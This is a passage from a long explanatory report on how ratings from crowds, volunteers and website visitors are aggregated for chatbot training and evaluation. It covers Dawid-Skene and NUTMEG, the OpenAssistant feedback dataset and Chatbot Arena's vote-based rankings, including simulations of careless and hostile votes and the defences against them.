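| Dawid-Skene | table of errors per rater | 71.6 | 96.0 | 61.3 |
| LFC | the same, with prior assumptions | 71.5 | 96.0 | 61.6 |

On the relevance judgements, LFC scored 7.4 points higher than the majority vote, but CATD scored 8.9 points lower. ZenCrowd and CATD became less accurate once there were four or more answers per document, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that poor raters caused this. GLAD is more complex, but it was slightly less accurate than the majority vote and took more than an hour and a half to process the relevance data, compared with 11 seconds for Dawid-Skene.

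Raters of chatbots often give a score instead of a label, but the benchmark has only one dataset of scores. In it, ten raters scored each of 700 short texts for emotions such as anger, on a scale from −100 to 100. The plain mean did best, with a typical error of 17.8 points. The median had an error of 21.3, and the three rules that weighted raters had errors of 19.0 to 25.9.

The average rater's error on these texts was 28.9 points. If ten raters had made independent errors of that size, their mean would have been off by only about 9 points. A correlation of 0.3 between any two raters' errors would raise that to roughly 17.8 points, although mistakes in the reference scores would have the same effect. If the raters did share that much error, no way of weighting them could have removed most of it.

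### The puzzle of the adult-content labels

The dataset in the benchmark that comes closest to safety judgements contains 11,040 websites, which 825 raters sorted by suitability for children, from "general audience" to "porn". Zheng and colleagues applied ten aggregation rules to it. Accuracy ranged only from 35.3% to 36.5%, and it stopped improving after about five raters per website. On the face of it, the crowd misclassified nearly two thirds of the websites, and no rule could correct the errors.

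The same paper gives the average rater's accuracy on these websites as 65%, and it doesn't explain why the combined labels are so much less accurate. That average counts every rater equally, but most people label a few websites while a handful label thousands, so the combined labels could be less accurate than the average rater if the busiest raters were far worse than everyone else. The gap would have to be very large, however. Accuracy rose as the researchers went from one answer per website to five, so a single answer picked at random must have been right less than about 36% of the time.

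Later results make a fault in the scoring more likely. Ustalov, Pavlichenko and colleagues (2021), in *A General-Purpose Crowdsourcing Computational Quality Control Toolkit for Python*, applied five rules to datasets with the same names. Their accuracy on products, tweets and relevance was within three points of the 2017 figures for the rules that both papers tested. On adult content they got between 74.8% and 76.6%, about 40 points higher, and did not comment on the difference. Sheshadri and Lease had already found that the majority vote was 88.1% accurate on a smaller set of 333 websites with the same kind of label.

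The descriptions of the data do not match either. Zheng and colleagues checked their labels against 1,517 reference labels, but *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) lists only 333 for the same 11,040 websites. The 2017 paper describes four options, but *Datasets on Crowdsourcing*, a catalogue from the Tsinghua University research group of one of that paper's authors, lists five. The low scores probably came from faulty reference labels or from an error in matching them to the raters' answers, but the published papers do not establish which, or rule out another cause.

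If the reference labels were wrong, the levelling-off after five raters is weak evidence about crowds, since better labels cannot score well against wrong ones. The rules do seem to differ little in accuracy. In the 2021 results, the five rules were within two points of one another, and the majority vote was 1.5 points more accurate than Dawid-Skene. The raters' judgements of these websites were therefore much better than the 2017 paper suggests, and the choice of rule made hardly any difference.

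Sheshadri and Lease warned in 2013 that errors in reference labels could distort comparisons between aggregation rules. Such errors in gold questions would do more harm, because a developer would dismiss careful raters for disagreeing with a wrong answer.

### What test questions added

Developers can ask gold questions before the work starts, as a qualification test, or hide them among the ordinary items. Zheng and colleagues tried both, but used the answers only to inform the aggregation rule, not to dismiss anyone.

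The researchers used a qualification test of 20 items with known answers to set each rater's starting weight. Only the tweet raters had taken a real test. For the other datasets, the researchers simulated one by drawing 20 of each rater's answers at random. Eight rules could use the results. On the tweets, which had 20 raters each, the test changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. On product matching, with three raters per pair, it raised the F1 score by 0.8 to 2 points for six of the seven rules tested. The largest gain was ZenCrowd's on the relevance judgements, at 7 points, but this only brought it from well below the majority vote to one point above it. On the emotion scores, the test made two of the three rules less accurate.

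Hidden gold questions were somewhat more dependable. Zheng and colleagues revealed the true answers to as many as half the items and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy generally rose with the number of known answers, but it again barely improved on the tweets, and only a few rules gained much. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carl, a single known answer changed the outcome because there were few votes. With 20 votes on every item, the rule can already identify careless raters from their votes.

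Test questions also require developers to pay for answers they already know, and many raters don't want to take an unpaid test. On these results, adding test scores to the aggregation rule is unlikely to improve labels when a developer already has many votes per item. Tests may still make raters more careful, as the fear of rejection seemed to do among the paid Planet Hunters workers, but Zheng and colleagues could not measure this because the raters had already given their answers.

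### When weighting raters helps

Five datasets is a small sample. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on 19. On average, the majority vote was right 82.0% of the time and Dawid-Skene 83.1%. The best of the nine published alternatives reached 83.5%, as did a new rule that Li and colleagues proposed. Only the new rule and GLAD beat the majority vote consistently enough for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

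Li and colleagues think that earlier research made weighting look more useful than it usually is, because it concentrated on data with three or fewer answers per item or with many bad raters. In practice, developers tend to collect five or more answers per item and screen raters by their past record, which leaves little to correct. Tables of errors helped most where raters were much better at recognising some categories than others, as with facial expressions and photographs of ducks. They did worse where some categories were rare or raters had labelled too few items. With five categories, a table has 25 entries, so someone who has labelled 30 websites provides barely more than one answer per entry.

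This fits the results from the aerial photographs of the Louisiana coast, where Dawid-Skene improved the paid workers' labels but worsened the volunteers'. Weighting relies on differences in how careful raters are. These differences are large when some people are careful and others click at random, and a good rule can detect them. If everyone is about equally careful, the estimated differences are mostly chance, and weighting by them adds error. The choice of rule therefore matters most for a crowd with mixed motives, and a developer who has recruited and paid raters well has less to gain from a sophisticated one.

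There is less evidence on preference comparisons. Ustalov and colleagues ranked items from people's choices between pairs, first with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula and then with a version that also estimates each rater's skill and bias. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect. The extended version raised the score from 0.54 to 0.63 for comparisons of how hard texts were to read, but lowered it slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87, for 84,543 comparisons of people's ages in photographs. Both tasks had reference answers, which a choice between two polite chatbot replies may not have. The Thai survey that Kagrecha and colleagues used is closer to that situation, and there a better rule helped mainly with graded answers.

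### When there is more than one right answer

Dawid-Skene and related methods assume that every item has one true answer and that any other answer is a mistake. This is correct for shop listings but not for a joke that offends one group and amuses another. Applying the assumption to the joke also affects how much the offended group's votes count on every other item.

Suppose that most raters find 80 out of 100 answers safe, while a minority consider 20 of those 80 harmful. Dawid-Skene would treat the majority's view as the truth and estimate that minority raters give false alarms on a quarter of the safe answers. If the majority's false-alarm rate is 5%, and both groups catch 90% of the answers that everyone considers harmful, a "harmful" vote from a majority rater multiplies the odds that an answer is harmful by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, while one from a minority rater multiplies them by only 0.9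 / 0.25 = 3.6. A simple majority vote would also overrule the minority on the 20 disputed answers, but it would give their votes full weight on the other 80.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, present a rule that tries to separate careless raters from groups that really do see things differently. It allows each group its own true answer to each item. A rater either gives the group's answer or, in the researchers' term, "spams", which means answering out of habit. If θ is the share of items on which the rater is not spamming, then

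P(rater gives answer a) = θ × (1 if a is the group's answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × P(a | rater is spamming).

Carl would have a θ near zero and a habit of always answering "safe". A minority rater who consistently agrees with the rest of the minority would have a θ near 1, no matter how often the majority disagreed.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, in which they knew every rater's real opinion. They created 150 raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in another, and 500 items with five ratings each. They then varied how many items divided the groups and how often raters spammed. As the groups disagreed on more items, the majority vote, Dawid-Skene, LFC and two similar rules still recovered the majority's opinion but got the minority's wrong increasingly often. NUTMEG recovered both fairly well. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with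 the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the older rule it most resembles.

Minority opinions were still harder to recover, mainly because there were so few minority ratings. With five raters drawn from such a crowd, about a third of the items have no minority rater and another two fifths have just one. A single dissenting vote could be a real difference of opinion or a mistake. Where a group has not rated an item, NUTMEG can guess its opinion from other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot.

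The simulation favoured NUTMEG because Ivey and colleagues generated the data using the method's own assumptions. Members of real groups disagree with each other, and NUTMEG counts a conservative who disagrees with other conservatives as careless, just as Dawid-Skene does with a minority rater. The developer also has to decide which groups to distinguish and know which group each rater belongs to. Even so, on real data with raters' demographic details, models trained on NUTMEG's labels made significantly better predictions than models trained on labels from the traditional rules.

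A developer whose raters apply a written policy can accept Dawid-Skene's assumption that each item has one correct label, at least where the policy is clear. A developer who wants to know what different communities find harmful would do better to keep a separate label for each group or record how the votes split. If the chatbot gives everyone the same reply, the developer still has to choose one view or some compromise, and the raters' answers alone do not determine which.

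## OpenAssistant: 13,500 volunteers build a feedback dataset

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that collected human feedback for training chatbots in 2023, when companies mostly paid for such feedback and kept it private. *open assistant release* (Stanley, 2023), written by one of its developers, describes the aim as a fully open alternative to services like ChatGPT, built with the AI group LAION. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that by the first release, more than 13,500 volunteers had completed over 625,000 small tasks, about 46 each on average. They had produced 461,292 quality ratings and most of the 161,443 messages, which were in 35 languages and about 5% of which came from language models.

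### From a prompt to a ranked reply

The volunteers built conversations as trees. One person wrote an opening prompt, several others answered it as the assistant, and others continued as the user, so a single prompt branched into several conversations. The website handed out one step at a time, so if somebody wrote one reply and never came back, the project kept the reply and gave the next step to another person.

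Three people reviewed each message under the settings listed in the paper, though these settings changed over time. Reviewers said whether the message was spam and whether it broke a guideline, for instance by containing hate speech, sexual content or personal details. They could also rate its quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness on five-point scales. The website automatically removed messages that several people had marked as spam, and moderators checked possible breaches of the guidelines. Other volunteers then ranked the competing replies from best to worst.

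Under the guidelines, raters had to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and keep their personal beliefs out of their ratings. A good reply to a medical question had to include a warning about the dangers, an acknowledgement that a language model can be wrong and advice to consult a professional, but it still had to answer the question. In the painkiller example, the answer with the poison helpline would therefore have ranked above the refusal, provided it included those warnings.

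In Coyne's terms, these instructions made the raters an extension of the designers. But Kilcher and colleagues say they combined several rankings because of the "high variance in human preferences", a reason that treats the raters as evidence of what people like. If raters disagreed because they wanted different things from a chatbot, merging their rankings hid those differences.

### Points and leaderboards

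Volunteers could choose their tasks, and they wrote far more prompts than the project could use. Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the first release, 52,159 were single prompts waiting to be drawn by lottery for replies. Writing a good reply took more effort than writing a prompt and often required some research, although many volunteers said they enjoyed writing replies most.

The organisers gave more points for the harder work to encourage it, and published daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A reply earned many of its points later, if other volunteers ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if others marked it as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most negative labels, reports and down-votes. Unlike the pay schemes in the Planet Hunters experiment, this system tied part of the reward to quality, but only as other volunteers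 judged it, so a reply with a confident factual error could still earn points if the raters missed the error.

The points may also have tempted some people to paste in text from ChatGPT. The organisers banned users they caught doing so and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some of this text probably remained. By the final release in November 2023, reviewers or moderators had rejected 19,296 of 208,584 messages, about 9%, according to OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*. Many of these just had the wrong language tag and were not spam.

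Kilcher and colleagues did not test whether the leaderboards brought in more or better work. They surveyed volunteers through the project's chat server and received 270 replies, from about 2% of the volunteers. Respondents gave varied reasons for taking part. Although 96% were glad they had contributed, only 62% found the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive. Many probably cared more about the project's purpose than about the work. People who had tried one task and left were unlikely to see the survey, so it is better evidence of why volunteers stayed than of why they left.

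The volunteers were far from representative of the public. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% identified as male and that the median age was 26. English was the most common language because the project started among English-speaking programmers. Spanish came second after well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised the project. The final release contains 1,405 messages in Esperanto and 14 in Hindi.

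### A few people do most of the work

Kilcher and colleagues also warn that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant share of the data. This is normal for volunteer projects. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni followed 100,386 participants in seven projects on the science website Zooniverse for each project's first 180 days. On average, the 73% of participants who never returned after their first day did 15% of the work, while the most active tenth did 79%.

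Even regular participants came less often over time. Among people with at least seven active days, the average gap between visits grew from 5.2 days after the first to 8.3 days after the sixth. New participants kept arriving, often after publicity such as an article in *Time* magazine, but there were too few to replace the lost work. Sauermann and Franzoni cite similar concentration in science projects designed as games, so OpenAssistant's points and levels probably did not prevent it.

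If OpenAssistant's rankings were as concentrated as the work on Zooniverse, and the website assigned them without regard to how active people were, the most active tenth would have supplied at least two of the three rankings for 89% of prompts:

3 × 0.79² × 0.21 + 0.79³ = 0.39 + 0.49 = 0.89 (rounded).

If every volunteer had been equally likely to supply each ranking, the figure would have been under 3%.

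Uneven activity would reduce precision, but the greater risk is that active volunteers differ from the rest in a consistent way, for example by being more tolerant of risky answers. Suppose each volunteer has a personal lean, and activity is equal within the most active tenth and within the rest. The average lean of 13,500 volunteers would then be about as precise as that of 2,100 equally active people. Real activity is more uneven, so the true number would be lower, but probably still large for a project of this size.

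### Merging three rankings

The project combined its rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. As *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) defines it, ranked pairs first counts how many voters prefer each option in every pair. It then goes through the results from the largest margin to the smallest, accepting each one unless it would create a circle with those already accepted.

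Suppose three raters rank three replies to the painkiller question. Reply A gives the daily limit and the helpline, B gives only the limit, and C declines to answer. Two raters rank them A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C. A and B each beat C by three votes to none, and A beats B by two to one. These results don't conflict, so the merged order is A, B, C.

The rule makes a difference when the majorities form a circle. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

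| Comparison | Votes | Margin | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 15 to 8 | 7 | accepts |
| B over C | 13 to 10 | 3 | accepts |
| A over B | 12 to 11 | 1 | skips, because it would close the circle |

The merged order is B, C, A, but other rules pick a different winner from the same votes. A rule that gives points for each position puts C first, and one that repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes puts A first.

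Ranked pairs loses this advantage with only three raters. Their majority preferences among three replies form a circle only if the rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, or the same pattern in reverse. Every comparison is then two votes to one, so there is no weakest result to drop, and the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. Kilcher and colleagues do not describe their tie-break. If raters ordered the replies at random, such a circle would arise in one case in eighteen, and probably less often if they partly agreed. In all other cases the majorities already form a consistent order, and ranked pairs returns that order.

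The paper's settings also allowed at most two replies to each message. With two replies and three raters, ranked pairs is just a majority vote. A different rule based on the same pairwise majorities would have changed very few rankings, so choosing ranked pairs probably had little effect on data quality.

Ranked pairs offers some protection against duplicate replies because it satisfies a condition called independence of clones, which *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains. If every rater places two near-identical replies next to each other, removing one cannot change whether a different reply wins. This helps if several volunteers paste in nearly the same text from ChatGPT. But Döring and colleagues show that adding a reply that every rater considers worse than an existing one can still change the winner.

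The rule has no such protection against very active raters. It merges each prompt's rankings separately and weights them equally, so someone who ranks replies to 1,000 prompts has a thousand times as much influence on the dataset as someone who ranks replies to one. Conitzer and colleagues treat who gives feedback as a separate question from which voting rule to use. They suggest selecting a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives.

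OpenAssistant's final release gives each message's author, each reply's merged rank, and the average and number of its ratings, but not who gave which ranking or rating. Other researchers therefore can't use these files to correct the weighting by counting each rater equally, estimate raters' reliability with Dawid-Skene, or look for groups of raters with NUTMEG.

Kilcher and colleagues trained reward models on the merged rankings and used them for reinforcement learning. This raised one model's score from 979 to 1,068 in a comparison judged by another language model, but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. They suspect the results were mixed partly because OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked answers written by people, whereas OpenAI's raters had compared answers from the model being trained. A reward model trained on rankings of human answers may have learned little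 about the mistakes that language models make. If so, neither more careful raters nor a better voting rule would have solved the problem.

### Checking the harm labels

Kilcher and colleagues checked the volunteers' judgements of harm against scores from Detoxify, a program that rates text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar features. They used 115,153 messages in five languages. Each of the three human labels they tested (hate speech, sexual content and "not appropriate") correlated with at least one Detoxify score, and vice versa.

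The "not appropriate" label was a poor choice for this comparison because the guidelines told volunteers to apply it to user prompts that lacked a clear request, which is unrelated to toxicity. Some volunteers may have followed this definition while others used the ordinary meaning of the words. A weak correlation could therefore reflect the label's wording rather than carelessness or disagreement about harm.

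Kilcher and colleagues also compared 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 that had passed moderation. Detoxify's average score for sexually explicit content was 1.39% for the deleted messages and 0.177% for the rest. For obscenity, the averages were 1.965% and 0.574%. They conclude that moderation was effective.

The deleted messages contained more toxic language on average than the kept ones, but the averages don't show that moderators removed most of it. Detoxify's scores, if read as probabilities, imply about 48 sexually explicit messages among those deleted and 126 among those kept. The second figure may be too high, because tiny scores on tens of thousands of harmless messages add up. Checking it would require reading a sample of the kept messages.

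Most deleted messages had low Detoxify toxicity scores. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that moderators removed some for factual errors or bad grammar. Moderators also had to delete every reply below a deleted message. Detoxify measures toxic language, so it is a limited check on safety judgements. A polite answer that gave the wrong dose of a painkiller would probably get a low score.

### When volunteers leave

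The project lasted less than a year. The first release contained about 1,900 messages a day from 16 January to 12 April 2023. Between then and 5 November, the total grew by about 230 a day. The comparison is rough, because the organisers limited how many conversations could be active at once and may have filtered the two releases differently.

In October, Kilcher announced that the project was closing. According to Willison's summary of the announcement in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, other teams had already used the data for training, and the organisers could no longer justify the work of running and moderating the website. When JuliaBonita complained about poor communication in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, someone replied on behalf of the founding team that its members all had other obligations and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over. The project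 therefore depended on the motives of its few organisers as well as those of the crowd.

The dataset remained in use after the project ended. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counts 22,079 usable English prompts in the dataset's first release, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* includes a tool for downloading and preparing the data. *ReSURE* (2025), which concerns training chatbots on data of uneven reliability, notes that conversations starting from the same question vary in quality. This variation is a drawback when training a chatbot to imitate every reply, but training a reward model requires both good and bad replies.

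When volunteers lose interest, a project gets fewer answers, and those who stay may take less care. Extra votes can offset this carelessness if it is random. But the loss of volunteers can also change the verdict without anyone taking less care. Suppose the most active tenth of volunteers supply 79% of the ratings and call 30% of borderline answers harmful, while everyone else calls 50% harmful. The pooled figure is 34%, compared with 48% if each person counted equally. If the occasional raters then do half as much, with everyone's opinions unchanged, the pooled figure falls to 32%.

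Recruitment can make this second problem worse. Sauermann and Franzoni advise organisers to keep attracting new contributors and to bring back former ones, and OpenAssistant's publicity in Spanish brought in many messages. But each appeal changes whose views the dataset contains, because it reaches one particular promoter's audience. To correct for this, organisers need to know who the raters are and which groups are missing. Even then, reweighting cannot supply the opinions of people who never took part.

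A later project tries to avoid relying on sustained enthusiasm. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser extension that collects conversations people are already having with open chatbots, so they don't have to visit a special website or complete extra tasks. The extension waits before uploading a conversation, and users can ask to have theirs removed later, though copies may already have spread. This method introduces another kind of selection. The terms of use ask people not to share sensitive conversations, so the collection probably under-represents private matters such as health, where a chatbot's mistakes can do serious harm.

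## Chatbot Arena: rankings built from unpaid visitors' votes

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, also collects judgements from people who have come for something else, in this case free use of leading AI models. As visitors use the models, the site asks them to compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and AI developers soon began treating its public ranking as a standard measure of quality. Visitors' preferences often have nothing to do with safety, but researchers have studied careless votes, hostile votes and the way AI companies use the site, so we can compare how much damage each does.

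### How the site works

A visitor types a question and sees answers from two models, without their names. The visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. Votes cast after the reveal don't count, according to the investment analysts at Contrary Research. Visitors write their own questions, so the site can't insert gold questions. Each question normally gets a single vote, from the person who asked it, so errors have to average out over many different questions.

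The project has since become a company. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The University of California's investment arm had co-led an earlier round, which the company, then called LMArena, announced in *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

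Arena sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform, based on visitors' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. Companies cannot pay to get a model on or off the public ranking, according to the podcast Latent Space, which interviewed Arena. Even so, Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, so its treatment of them deserves as much scrutiny as the visitors' votes.

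### From votes to scores

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. A reward model scores each answer separately, whereas Arena gives each AI model one score for all its answers. The scores use a scale borrowed from chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) / 400)).

A lead of 70 points gives A a 60% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. To go from votes to points, one turns the formula round:

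lead = 400 × log₁₀(share of wins / share of losses).

Arena fits all the models' scores together, so it can compare two models that voters have never seen side by side. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time.

That prediction relies on the assumption that one number per model is enough. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time and over the same number of votes, the three models get identical scores. The ranking then doesn't show that visitors had a clear preference within every pair.

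Arena lists a publicly released model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes and evenly matched opponents, the score's standard error (its typical chance error) is about 11 points. That is large compared with the gaps between good models. In a sample ranking published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's scoring code, seven consecutive models from five companies scored between 1,061 and 1,079.

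### Careless votes

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of bad vote. Apathetic votes come from people who want to use the free chatbot and click on either answer without caring which is better. Adversarial votes come from people who want to change a model's rank. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best with a question that has no clearly better answer. The paper finds that if 10% of votes are apathetic or adversarial, a model's rank can change by up to five places.

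The finding comes from a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, who took 55,000 votes that the site had released, covering 64 models, and treated the resulting ranking as the true one. They then replaced some of the votes with random ones, recalculated the ranking and checked where three models ranked. In a second simulation, a malicious developer voted for its own model whenever it thought it recognised that model's answer.

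| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes | 10% adversarial votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |

With 10% random votes, one of the three models rose five places, another fell five, and the third did not move. Adversarial votes moved all three up, two of them by more than five places.

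Five places sounds like a lot, but random votes shouldn't change the order much if there are enough votes in total. If a model beats another 60% of the time and 10% of the votes become coin flips, its win rate falls to

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%,

and its lead shrinks from 70 points to 63. If visitors are equally careless about every pair of models, all the leads shrink in much the same way and the order stays as it was. By Lee's rule of thumb for the number of votes a study needs, the developer can make up for the coin flips by collecting 23% more votes.

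Most of the movement in the simulation was therefore probably chance. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which is hard to explain in any other way. With 55,000 votes, each of the 64 models had about 1,700 on average, giving a typical chance error of 8 points. Zhao and colleagues note that how often a model appears affects how easily its rank changes. By October 2024 the site had collected about two million votes on more than 150 models, an average of up to 27,000 per model, which gives a chance error of about 2 points. In a dataset of that size, random votes would mainly affect the ranks of models that were nearly tied.

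Nobody knows how many of the votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues chose the 10% for the simulation and say they could not estimate the true share, because no one had studied how ordinary visitors to such sites behave. Even if half the votes were random, a 60% win rate would only fall to 55%, which leaves the better model ahead by 35 rating points. Measuring the lead equally well would take four times as many votes, but a site with millions of visitors can probably get them.

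### Votes cast to change the result

Hostile votes are harder to offset because they all push in the same direction. If 10% of the votes between two equal models always go to the same one, that model wins 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55% of the time and gains a lead of 35 points. In the sample ranking, a gain of that size would lift the last of the seven closely ranked models above the first.

| Better model's true win rate | True lead | Lead with 10% coin flips | Lead if 10% always vote for the other model |
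|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −35 |
| 52.6% | 18 | 16 | −19 |
| 60% | 70 | 63 | 28 |
| 76% | 200 | 176 | 134 |

If ten per cent of votes are hostile, they can overturn any lead of less than 39 points, however large the site grows. A hostile vote therefore does far more harm than an indifferent one.

A saboteur may find it difficult to supply 10% of a large site's votes, but needs only to target the votes on one model. If a model has 10,000 honest votes and wins half of them, another 1,000 votes in its favour raise its win rate to 54.5% and its score by about 32 points. Using an offline copy of the site, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that an attacker could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no protection against bots. Hiding the models' names did not prevent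 this.

The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. The developers began adding a login and reCAPTCHA tests, which try to tell people from programs. Huang and colleagues estimate that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues had got 100 automated votes past the earlier protection. They made every vote a tie to avoid promoting any model.

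Each defence risks putting off honest visitors, who get nothing for voting carefully and can easily go elsewhere. The login doesn't seem to have put them off. According to Latent Space, people kept using the site because they could sign in and return to old conversations.

These simulations measure what hostile votes could do, but neither study estimated how many real votes are hostile. There is certainly a motive for casting them. Zhao and colleagues mention that Google's chief scientist cited a high rank on the site as proof of a new model's success.

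### Careful raters who disagree

To study arbitrary votes, Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students keenly interested in language models. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. They rated answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on qualities including reasoning, organisation and writing style.

The students agreed very little. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the highest of 20 scores was 0.27, and five were below zero. Four students are too few to estimate how much visitors in general disagree, but their scores show that careful, interested raters can still disagree. If Arena excluded raters who disagreed with the rest, it could lose many careful ones, and a saboteur could escape notice by asking questions on which people normally disagree.

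Zhao and colleagues don't regard arbitrary votes as noise. If two models answer most questions equally well, votes between them should split evenly and their scores should be equal. But an even split can also come from careless voting or from a real division of opinion. Suppose half of all visitors strongly want a chatbot to take sides on a political controversy and the other half strongly object. A model that takes sides and one that declines would each win half of these comparisons and get the same scores as if nobody had noticed a difference.

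### Private tests and unequal data

A ranking can also mislead when every rater is honest and the formula works as intended. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the site favoured large AI companies in two ways. First, the site let some of them test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. The paper identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Second, some companies received far more of the site's data than others. The researchers estimate that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, partly because the site showed closed models more often and removed fewer of them.

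Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score has usually been raised by chance. With 3,000 votes on each version, the typical chance error is about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 13 points too high on average.

Arena replied that it had calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to this simple estimate. It objected to a figure of more than 100 points, which it said came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It also said that the gain disappears as new visitors vote, and that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any company test as many versions as the site has room for.

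An 11-point gain is small on the overall scale, but it would move the seventh model in the sample ranking up to fifth. If the 3,000 early votes stay in the calculation, the first 2,000 new votes only reduce the excess to about 7 points. Arena said that if the company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 votes from after the release.

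The versions in a real test differ, so a company can gain more than this by choosing the one visitors like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That depends on how closely visitors' tastes match what the developer's customers need. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper on AI, argues that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions.

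The dispute over data raises the same issue. Singh and colleagues trained models on data from the site and found relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the figure is weak evidence about scores on the live site. That is a fair objection to the figure, but a model trained on visitors' questions and votes probably gets better at pleasing those visitors, and a company with a fifth of the data has more opportunity to train models this way than one with hardly any. Arena says that it shows the best models more often to make the site more useful, and that large companies often have several of them.

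Arena could address the first problem by publishing the score of every version a company tests, and the second by giving all developers the same data. A different scoring formula would not solve them, and neither would more careful visitors, since the visitors' votes did not cause either one.

### Correcting for length and style

The scoring formula can help when raters share a known habit. Visitors may prefer long, neatly formatted answers even when the content is no better, which would reward models for padding. Arena says it chose Bradley-Terry partly because it is easy to extend with other features of an answer, and it uses such an extension to control for style. In a simplified version with length as the only feature, the formula becomes

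P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score + b × d) / 400)),

where d is how much longer A's answer is and b is the number of points that extra length is worth to visitors. The site doesn't have to choose b in advance, because it can estimate b from the votes together with the models' scores.

If a model beats its rival 60% of the time overall but only 53% of the time when the two answers are equally long, correcting for length cuts its lead from 70 points to about 21. The correction requires comparisons in which the usually wordier model's answer was no longer than its rival's. If one model's answers were always twice as long as the other's, the votes between those two models alone could not separate the effect of length from that of quality.

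However, longer answers are sometimes better. In the painkiller example, the answer with the daily limit, the warning signs and the helpline is longer than the refusal because it contains more useful information. Votes don't show whether visitors liked the length itself or the extra information, so correcting for length may take away points that the model deserved. This kind of correction also works only for features that a program can measure. Arena can count words and headings, but it would have to find confident factual errors before it could correct for them.

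### Learning who pays attention

Ordinary chatbots collect votes too. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to tell which of these users are paying attention, without gold questions or a second opinion. The developer takes the two answers from different models, one of which is generally better. Attentive users should choose the better model's answers more often, while careless ones will choose each about half the time. If m is the better model's win rate among fully attentive users and a is a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, then

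P(the user picks the better model's answer) = 1/2 + a × (m − 1/2).

Like Dawid-Skene, the method alternates between two estimates. The first is how attentiveness varies across all users, and the second is how attentive each user is likely to be. The developer then trains only on the attentive users' votes. Cai and Li report that this improved the resulting models.

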